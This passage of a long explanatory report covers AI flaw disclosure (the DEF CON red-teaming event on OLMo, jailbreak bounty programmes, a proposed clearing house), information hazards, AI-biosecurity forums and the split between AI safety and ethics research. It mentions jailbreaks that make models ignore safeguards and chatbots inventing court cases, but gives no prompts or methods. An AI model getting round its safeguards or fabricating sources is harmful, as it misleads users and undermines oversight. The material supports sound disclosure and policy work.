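When the organisers returned to DEF CON in 2024, they changed the design and asked people to find flaws in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. This definition covers failures that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot inventing court cases for a lawyer. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 in bounties.

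The event revealed a disagreement about what counts as evidence. In computer security, one successful break-in proves that a system is insecure. But a language model's answers vary, and its makers expect some to be bad, so one bad answer may prove nothing new. The judges wanted evidence of systematic failure. Many hackers submitted single examples, and the judges rejected most reports at the first stage.

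The judges then offered $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic flaw. Hackers submitted so many single examples of one kind that the judges stopped paying for them after the first day. One security engineer who had sent in single examples was frustrated by the first rejections and the end of the $50 payments. But after several conversations with the judges, he learned to build a systematic case, and he left with $2,350. The small early payments had kept him interested long enough to learn. The reports also helped the judges discover that they had set up the model's safety filter more loosely than they had meant to.

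This is an example of what a meeting can do that a written policy can't. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed if they had not been able to talk to participants on the spot, so the method may not work as well online with thousands of strangers.

### Reporting flaws in AI, 2025 and 2026

Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI in their policies, and those that did were most open to reports of problems that resembled traditional security flaws. They treated model theft as a proper subject for a report about 90% of the time, but did so only 27% of the time for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and 17% for false answers. Yet most recorded incidents involved what AI systems had said or shown to people.

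At a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI, participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and a better way to pass reports on. They developed these proposals in a 2025 paper. In September 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also proposed adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards, in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. The two agencies thought new bounty programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic could help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

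Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. To report one related to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. The company then graded the report by criteria the researcher could not see. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a very serious jailbreak in October 2025, the company sent only an automated reply.

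Both authors have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper looks for such flaws and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. But the survey by Piao and colleagues found a similar pattern a year earlier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also fear that a written record of a risk will help someone sue them. If so, better email addresses for reporting flaws won't be enough to solve the problem.

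Their remedy is a clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade reports by one public standard, tell every affected company and the relevant governments at once, and let researchers publish after a fix. A first version of the reporting system already exists in FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) developed with 49 experts from 32 organisations and introduced in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A flaw in one model often affects others, and a researcher who reports it to a dozen companies could spend a day or more filling in their forms. FLARE-AI asks for one report, with six required answers, and prepares it for everyone who needs it.

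In July 2026 FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its connections include CERT/CC, whose staff can review a report and arrange disclosure among the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon and advised the project, wants AI researchers to learn from computer security and to "change it where it needs to be changed" (Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*).

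AI is meanwhile straining the system that AI researchers want to copy, because people now use AI to find software flaws and to write reports of flaws that do not exist. At a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026), which catalogues known software flaws, participants described a growing workload at every stage from checking reports to repairing code. Many free software maintainers are volunteers. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how bounty programmes have had to change. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that coordinated disclosure still works but that everything now happens faster. An AI clearing house that paid for reports would probably attract similar junk reports. McGregor and colleagues had already recommended filtering reports by the sender's record as one defence.

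### What nobody can patch

Coordinated disclosure rests on the assumption that a fix will make the secret mostly harmless. This is usually true of software, but not of a method for making a dangerous pathogen, which nobody can recall after publication.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for any risk that comes from spreading true information. The forum post *Types of information hazards* lists several of Bostrom's categories. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the danger lies in the details. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already available. Kaminsky withheld the data in July 2008 but could not avoid the idea and attention hazards, since he had to tell people why they should install the fix.

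AI falls between software and biology in how easily flaws can be fixed. A company that runs a model as a service can change it for all users at once, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that flaws are also harder to locate than in ordinary software, because a model depends more on data than on a programmer's logic. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even a quick fix cannot take back an answer that a model has already given, so if the answer concerned a pathogen, the biological danger would remain after the company repaired its model.

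| | Computer security | AI | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Publish details after a delay | Academics publish openly; companies hold back much about their strongest models | Publish full methods in a journal |
| Who hears about a danger early | Makers of the affected software, often through CERT/CC | Usually one company, if it accepts the report | No standard list |
| When secrecy ends | When a fix is out or the agreed time has passed | Sometimes never, under a non-disclosure agreement | No natural end, as there may be no fix |

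Biologists have had little practice at deciding whether to withhold results, as the 2011 flu papers showed. Security researchers make such decisions all the time and have settled on compromises, such as publishing a demonstration that a flaw is real but not a complete tool for exploiting it.

Anthropic's reporting rules differ by subject. In 2026 it opened a channel where anyone can report jailbreaks related to cyberattacks without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but its channel for biological and chemical weapons stayed closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to one of Anthropic's models over its cyber abilities. That may well explain the timing, but there is also a good reason to treat biology more strictly. After a report becomes public, defenders can repair software more easily than they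 can protect people from a biological weapon.

Secrecy could still be much narrower than it is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the exact prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix, and tell governments and other affected companies. This would protect the most dangerous data without hiding the fact that a safeguard had failed. It would create some attention hazard, but that seems acceptable if it lets outsiders know how well the safeguards work.

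### How closed meetings keep secrets

The Oxford workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for employees to criticise their own company. It does little about information hazards, because participants may still repeat the information. A meeting about dangerous details needs a stricter promise, such as the one made on John Glass's video call about mirror bacteria not to repeat anything.

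Organisers can also brief people in stages, adding each group only when it has something useful to do. Kaminsky told a few experts first, then manufacturers. He warned the public once he had a fix to offer, and finally presented the details at a conference. The mirror-life scientists likewise briefed governments and funders before they published, but they had no fix to offer and could only ask people not to start work on mirror life.

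Closed meetings carry their own risk, because people who keep a secret may benefit from keeping it. Intelligence agencies hold back some software flaws so that they can use them for spying. In 2018 the NCSC published the process by which it decides whether to reveal such flaws. Its technical director, Ian Levy, told Euronews (2018) that the default is to disclose and "there's got to be a good reason not to". An agency isn't neutral when it judges its own reasons, but critics can at least hold it to a public default. Biosecurity specialists could also adopt a written process, though they would often need a more cautious default.

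### Where AI developers and biosecurity specialists meet

The gap in the Oxford guest list has begun to close. In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also works on biological threats, held the first meeting of what became the AIxBio Global Forum, with more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers. Members who chose to be listed in NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University.

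Much of the work takes place in smaller technical groups. Teran reports in an article for NTI that two of them met online in autumn 2024, with more than 50 experts in all. One discussed AI tools that help scientists design proteins and other biological parts. Its members considered managed access, which limits a tool to suitable users and resembles the central service that Brundage and colleagues had proposed. They also reported on a project to record how people use such tools, so that a company asked to make DNA could better judge the customer's intentions. AI developers and DNA manufacturers would have to work together to set up that safeguard.

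In 2025 the forum issued a statement, backed by more than 35 experts, calling on governments, companies, scientists and funders to act. NTI then arranged an event in Geneva for delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention (NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025)). Such statements are easy to sign, as AI researchers showed at Asilomar in 2017, so the technical groups are a better test of whether the two communities can work together.

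AI developers increasingly test whether their models could help someone misuse biology, and use the results to decide on safeguards or release. But testers work in different ways, so a model may seem more dangerous in one country than in another only because testers there gave it better tools. In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI announced the newest group, which brings together evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to make results comparable. The group plans to agree on shared terminology and on the minimum that every test report should contain.

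The group distinguishes between tests of a model, a complete system, its safeguards, and how much AI improves a person's performance. NTI (2026) stresses that none of these directly measures biological risk. For example, a model might answer difficult questions about a pathogen without enabling a novice to do anything in a laboratory.

A common report would work rather like the form that let trappers and zoologists cooperate at the Berkeley museum. Evaluators in Beijing and London could use it to compare results without first agreeing on how worried to be. The US standards agency NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security so that members of its AI consortium can share ways of testing models. But the reporting rules from NTI's group will be voluntary, and each company will still decide which results should delay a release.

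## Why do AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers ought to find cooperation easier than AI developers and biosecurity specialists do, since they study the same systems and both think companies take too little care. But when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI models, some of the letter's harshest critics were AI ethics researchers whose work it cited.

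The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the people and companies that deploy it. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four co-authors, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

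### Two complaints

Mitchell's remark sums up the main complaint from AI ethics, that attention to extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) had blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems. A 2023 *Nature* editorial called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive, but *Big bang, low bar* disputes this.

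*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems, such as biased decisions and lost privacy. It supposedly does this by attracting hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, helping companies steer public debate towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

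Swoboda and colleagues answer each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They argue that ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than fear of extinction does, that executives were already powerful, and that executives in industries such as tobacco have usually played risks down. They also note that California's governor signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some trade-offs are real, because cleaning biased or toxic text out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their examples show that politicians still act on present harms, but not how much more politicians might have done if nobody had been talking about extinction.

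In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. People who read about catastrophe became more likely to think that AI could cause one, but they did not consistently worry less about present harms. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

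The second experiment did find some sign of distraction. Headlines about catastrophe lowered people's rating of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests and did not appear in the larger third experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. This gap is serious because Gebru's complaint was about the people who set the research agenda, and they may react differently from members of the public who read five headlines.

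AI safety researchers, in turn, complain that AI ethics researchers criticise society so broadly that engineers have too little to act on. An engineer can't tell from a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model's design or training.

This is fair to some of the work but not to the whole field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists practical tools from AI ethics, including bias detection methods and standard documents that describe a dataset or a model. Gebru and Mitchell led the papers that introduced two of these documents, datasheets and model cards. Some harms also have no technical remedy. If a bank refuses loans by algorithm and gives people no way to appeal, retraining the model won't create an appeals process.

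Engineers also can't reduce harm until somebody decides what counts as harm. A technical researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", and that in their own work they had assumed somebody had already done this.

### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers publish together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Only 609 of these papers, or 9.5%, contained keywords from both the safety list and the ethics list.

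They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links between people in the same camp.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev work on safety, and Eve, Finn, Gita and Hugo work on ethics. Four pairs within each camp have written together, and Ana has also written with Eve and with Finn. Eight of the ten pairs who have written together are in the same camp, so homophily is 80%. If people chose partners at random, it would be about 43%, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs are in the same camp.

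Ana is a bridge author, a researcher whose joint papers connect two communities that otherwise rarely write together. Suppose Ana also has two of the links within the safety camp. If she retires, four links disappear, and the remaining six each connect two researchers in the same camp. Homophily rises to 100%, and no chain of co-authors connects the camps.

In the real network, 83.1% of links joined authors from the same camp, a measure called homophily. The figure was 73.5% among links involving safety authors and 68.2% among those involving ethics authors. Both are lower than the total because each link between the camps is included in both camps' figures but counted only once overall. About 47 of every 100 links therefore joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the camps. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, only about 51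 links in 100 would have stayed within one, so the divide is large.

Roytburg and Miller next removed the authors with the most links, as in the example of Ana. Homophily rose to 85.8% without the top 100 and to 90.7% without the top 400, so well-connected authors account for a disproportionate share of the links between the camps.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection is fragile. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of bridging connections, but their analysis counts authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the camps. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network whichever camps they belong to, so the concentration is weak evidence about the divide.

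Their results also suggest that much of AI ethics consists of small groups that don't write with each other, rather than one close-knit camp. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. The figure was even lower for pairs of ethics authors, at 15.0%.

The study's safety keywords include general terms such as "testing" and "human feedback", so many of the "safety" authors may be engineers with no particular view about extinction. The study also excludes preprints, which many AI safety researchers rely on. Because it counts joint papers, it misses people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

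Authors with a mixed record make up 51% of the people in the network, yet the three homophily figures are exactly consistent with every link joining people from just two camps. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either assigned these authors to a camp or left them out, and they don't explain which. If they left these authors out, the headline figure excludes many of the people most likely to connect the two fields.

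### How each side treats the other's ideas

Researchers can take each other's ideas seriously without writing papers together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the contents of 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. Half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. The other half were AI safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it discussed the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out 19 papers with no full text online and used the scores to sort the rest into four modes of engagement.

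| Mode | What the paper does | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Says little or nothing about the other field's positions | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Includes both fields' concerns but avoids their disagreements | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the disagreements and looks for common ground | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
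| Radical confrontation | Rejects the other field's view of the problem | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengaged papers made up 95.4% of the total. Many of them don't fit Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's description of disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension. Someone who has found a better way to detect errors in a model may have no reason to bring up labour rights. Nobody can tell whether 95.4% is unusual without knowing how often papers in two other neighbouring fields discuss each other.

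The sorting is also rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves to check the model. Their agreement with it was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62 but made the check less independent. The count of 59 could easily have been somewhat higher or lower, though bridging would have been rare on any plausible count.

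AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. 40% of safety papers mentioned ethics, usually only in passing, while 25% of ethics papers mentioned safety. Researchers who feel ignored may have more reason to attack than those who feel secure, which could explain some of the difference in tone.

The two fields engaged with each other most often over how to make AI systems follow human values. About three in ten papers in each of the bridging and confrontational groups dealt with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten disengaged papers. Bridging papers used safety techniques to explore whose values a system should follow, while confrontational papers questioned whether anyone could combine disputed values into a single target. A shared topic may therefore lead to conflict as easily as to cooperation.

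### What keeps individuals apart

*Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026) surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17. It divided them into technical researchers, sociotechnical researchers (who study how people and AI systems affect each other), governance specialists and philosophers. Technical researchers worked across disciplines significantly less often than the sociotechnical and governance groups.

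When asked to rate four scenarios, the groups broadly agreed that human extinction and biased decisions were both high risks. They differed more over evidence. Technical researchers saw less advantage than sociotechnical researchers in studying real people rather than running automated tests. One technical researcher suspected that findings from interviews and similar methods might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher replied that you can learn a lot from ten people if you ask the right questions, but that an "obsession with scaling" makes this hard to explain.

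Money and career pressures may also keep researchers from working with the other camp, even when they want to. One participant estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared mainly about improving benchmark scores planned to slip social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies of people because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

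The researchers recruited most of the participants through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit set up partly to bring the two fields together. These participants are probably more open to the other field than most of their colleagues are, so their agreement about risk may not extend to the fields as a whole.

### A conference for both camps

IASEAI dates from 2024, and its president is Stuart Russell, according to doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. Russell had helped to organise the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part in the association's first conference, reports that it was held at the OECD's Paris headquarters on 6 and 7 February 2025, with speakers from universities, industry, government and civil society. The second, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters a year later, drew more than 800 researchers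 from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. The German research centre DFKI helped to run a workshop there on collaboration between disciplines. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference appeared in July 2026, giving people who work across the fields another place to publish.

Participants interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* welcomed the IASEAI conference but doubted that it had connected safety and ethics researchers. One governance specialist thought it still leaned towards AI safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". A sociotechnical researcher said the bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are two people's views, but Roytburg and Miller give a possible reason. The call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks, so people could attend and still hear mostly from their own side.

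Roytburg and Miller want IASEAI to run joint tracks and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. This would create more bridge authors, but it could also produce token partnerships. *Studying People to Study AI* warns of "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants to make a study look well founded but don't design that part properly. Requiring every paper to have a co-author from the other field would encourage researchers to add co-authors in a similar way.

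### Shared problems and structured disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think shared problems are a more promising place to start than shared communities or philosophies. They found several problems that both fields already study for different reasons.

| Shared problem | Main concern in AI ethics | Main concern in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | People can't understand or challenge decisions about them | Developers can't monitor or control what a model does |
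| Misleading tests | Tests may hide unfair results | Tests may miss poor performance, misuse or dangerous abilities |
| Models that anyone can download | Who is accountable, and who controls and can afford AI | Who might misuse them |
| Secrecy about training data | Consent, copyright and accountability | What the model has memorised and what it can do |

Misleading tests look like the easiest of these problems to work on together, because researchers in both fields already argue that many benchmarks fail to measure what their makers intended, and better tests would help both. Work on the combined behaviour of many AI systems is less developed. Only six of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field in some way addressed it.

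The two camps could also look for a shared reason to act. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. This gives AI safety researchers a reason to care about present harms. AI ethics researchers may find the argument less appealing, because it treats injustice as important for what it might lead to, and they think injustice is bad enough in itself.

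Some disagreements will remain, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest handling them through formal debates, workshops in which each side challenges the other, and joint red teaming. They also want people to distinguish disputes about facts from conflicts of values. The argument about distraction contains both. Researchers could investigate whether talk of extinction takes money away from research on fairness, but more data won't settle how much weight to give a possible future catastrophe against a present injustice.

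### Agreeing on what to do, but not why

People can also cooperate on policy without settling their differences. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same practical measure for different reasons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when people are unlikely to resolve their disagreement soon but need to act quickly. The idea resembles Galison's trading zones, except that here the two sides exchange political support.

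They suggest four areas where AI researchers could use it:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation
- protection of people from hidden manipulation and surveillance

Two people could draft a rule against manipulation together even if one supports it because companies already exploit their users and the other because a future government could use AI to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas expect policymakers to listen more to experts who present a joint proposal than to rival groups. They cite the scientists who united against anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. As a contrasting example, they cite nanotechnology researchers, whose public quarrel in 2003 left a crude picture of their field.

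Stix and Maas also see three drawbacks. An agreement may break down suddenly because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It may end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And it may be so vague that it changes nothing, like a promise that developers will "ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas would therefore tie any agreement to a specific measure, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. By that standard, many of the 23 Asilomar principles of 2017 were too general.

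Gebru and colleagues agreed with some of the pause letter's proposals but opposed the letter because they thought its reasoning drew attention to imaginary dangers. Signing would have meant helping to spread an argument they rejected. A statement listing only the proposals might have drawn more signatories from both camps, though it would probably have received less press coverage than one about human extinction.

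### When separation is useful

Most AI researchers are unlikely to work across the divide, and it might be bad if they did. Stix and Maas think that diversity within a scientific community is generally good, and they don't want the two groups to merge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that separate groups can pursue different lines of research without diluting them in a forced compromise. People who ignore the quarrel can also get on with technical work. Even confrontation can be useful, because it can reveal whose evidence counts and who decides what gets funded. An AI ethics researcher who depended on a safety laboratory for data and joint papers might hesitate to criticise it.

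The split between the two fields does more harm when researchers advise governments. Roytburg and Miller complain that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics leave out long-term catastrophic risks. Officials who read only the safety reports or only the UNESCO recommendations would learn about only some of the risks. Governments can fix this by including both groups when they commission advice, even if the groups don't do their research together.

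The case for joint research is strongest where one field's safeguards can undermine the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased language models' predictions against marginalised groups. A team that checked only for toxic speech would have judged those methods successful. Roytburg and Miller propose a single benchmark that would test both whether a model resists jailbreaks and whether it treats different groups fairly. Researchers could build it together even if they disagreed about the chance of human extinction.

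## How do mixed groups agree on priorities and divide the work?

Specialists from different fields can choose among hundreds of worthwhile projects, such as a benchmark that tests chatbots for both jailbreaks and fairness. They seldom agree on which should come first, and they rarely share a boss who could decide. Conveners have tried at least four ways to get a list of priorities from them: having participants score proposals in secret, vote on each item with a high threshold for approval, comment on a small committee's draft, or write separate statements and sign whichever they like.

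### Scoring proposals twice

In a horizon scan, experts propose emerging issues, score them, discuss them and score them again. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes a scan that ended with a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016. The 27 participants worked in Britain or the United States and included biologists, engineers, social scientists and people from industry and security. Each proposed two to five issues that could have a large effect on the world.

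The organisers had to stop vague proposals from winning. A broad topic such as the regulation of bioengineering usually outscores any narrow issue within it but is too general to help anyone make a decision. So the organisers sent everyone the same example at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research" was too broad, and a particular symposium about pausing gain-of-function research was too narrow. Changes in the regulation of gain-of-function experiments were about right.

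After the organisers merged duplicates, 70 issues remained. Participants saw them without the proposers' names and gave each a score from 1 to 1,000, based on how plausible, new and important it was. Before the organisers cut the list, participants rescued two issues they still wanted to discuss. Two or three people then looked into each of the 34 shortlisted issues. They were generally not experts on the issue and had not proposed it. At the workshop, participants discussed every issue in turn and scored it again in private. The 20 issues with the highest average scores made the final list, with a few adjustments. For example, participants voted to replace brain–machine interfaces because they thought the subject fell outside biological engineering.

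People use a 1,000-point scale differently, so the organisers standardised the scores. They subtracted each person's average from that person's scores, then divided the results by the person's standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores are spread.

Suppose a plant scientist and a virologist score four issues to help their group choose two priorities. The group adjusts each score by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. The plant scientist gives scores of 850, 550, 450 and 150, with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 250, so the top score becomes (850 − 500) ÷ 250 = 1.4. The virologist gives 870, 810, 790 and 730, with an average of 800 and a standard deviation of 50, so the top score also becomes 1.4. Without this adjustment, the plant scientist would have five times as much influence on the result as the virologist, just from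 using more of the scale.

The table gives each person's standardised scores before and after the discussion.

| Issue | Plant scientist | Virologist | Lawyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drives on farms | 1.4 → 1.4 | 0.2 → −0.2 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.60 → 0.47 |
| Edible vaccines | 0.2 → −0.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | −1.4 → −1.4 | 0.07 → −0.07 |
| Outsourced laboratories | −0.2 → −1.4 | −0.2 → −1.4 | −0.2 → −0.2 | −0.20 → −1.00 |
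| Misuse of brain chemicals | −1.4 → 0.2 | −1.4 → 0.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | −0.47 → 0.60 |

In the first round, gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population) and edible vaccines make the list. The lawyer then explains that police use of chemicals that act on the brain could weaken the treaty against chemical weapons. The other two move that issue from last place to second in their own rankings, which puts it at the top of the group's list and pushes edible vaccines off. Nobody has changed their first choice, so the virologist still thinks edible vaccines matter most, but the final list doesn't show this.

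The real participants didn't agree much either. Their first-round agreement was 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). This is small, though very unlikely to be due to chance, and Wintle and colleagues call it substantial and statistically highly significant. The correlation between a typical pair of participants' rankings was only 0.11. Averaging will produce a list of 20 from almost any set of scores, so the existence of a list is weak evidence that people agreed.

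More participants worked on food, farming and the environment than on health, yet the final list leaned towards medicine, so they don't seem to have simply voted for their own fields.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports on a second scan, with 38 participants from six continents, half of them new. They cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. This time the organisers asked participants to give every issue a different score, so nobody could rate everything as equally urgent. At the October 2019 workshop, whoever had proposed an issue had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken.

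The organisers also secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Four of their proposals made the final list, compared with an average of about one for every two participants. Two people are too few to prove that the method works, but it takes little effort and makes it easier to raise ideas that might sound silly. At the workshop, two other participants had the job of arguing against whatever view was winning.

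Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. They may be right, but 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop, so part of the change could come from having different voters. Chance could also explain a lot of it, since a random draw of 20 from the 41 shortlisted issues would have included about ten from outside the original top 20. First-round rank therefore barely predicted which shortlisted issues would make the final 20. Either the discussion mattered a great deal, or the scores near the cut-off were mostly noise. Having some participants rescore the issues without discussion would help to separate these explanations.

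Neither list shows funders which dangers matter most, because novelty counted towards the score. Wintle and colleagues report that some issues were left out because specialists already knew them too well, including the extreme risk from a small, malicious group with growing access to resources.

### Voting with a 90% threshold

The 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI settled disagreements with a simpler rule, keeping only the principles that at least 90% of attendees supported. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first condensed views from existing reports into a list of principles, then surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version, and 23 principles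 met the threshold. Gizmodo reports that the discussions were often contentious and that the organisers deliberately set a high bar.

Under this rule, just over a tenth of the attendees could block a principle. The principles that passed had very wide support, but people could support the same words for different reasons. One principle was that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities." Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but told the institute that "this principle bothers me." He thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and that this suggestion would distract people from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thought the same principle was a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and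 to prepare for that.

Weld and Yampolskiy would probably spend a research budget very differently. They could both sign this principle without changing their work because, unlike the agreements that Stix and Maas recommend, it had no specific measure attached.

The threshold also applied only to the people who attended. Bill Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, thought the principles on transparency were too narrow. He wrote in SSEC's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that he and two co-authors could have argued for a stronger principle if they had been invited.

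In April 2026, experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biology met at Asilomar and took another approach. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles that the conference secretariat adopted "on the basis of deliberations among more than 100 experts". It doesn't mention a vote, so readers can't tell how many of the experts agree with the principles. But a secretariat that needs nobody's approval can be more specific, and some of these principles are. One is that AI must never start or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that both civilian and military authorities must be able to audit any AI that supports decisions about their use.

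### Commenting on a committee's draft

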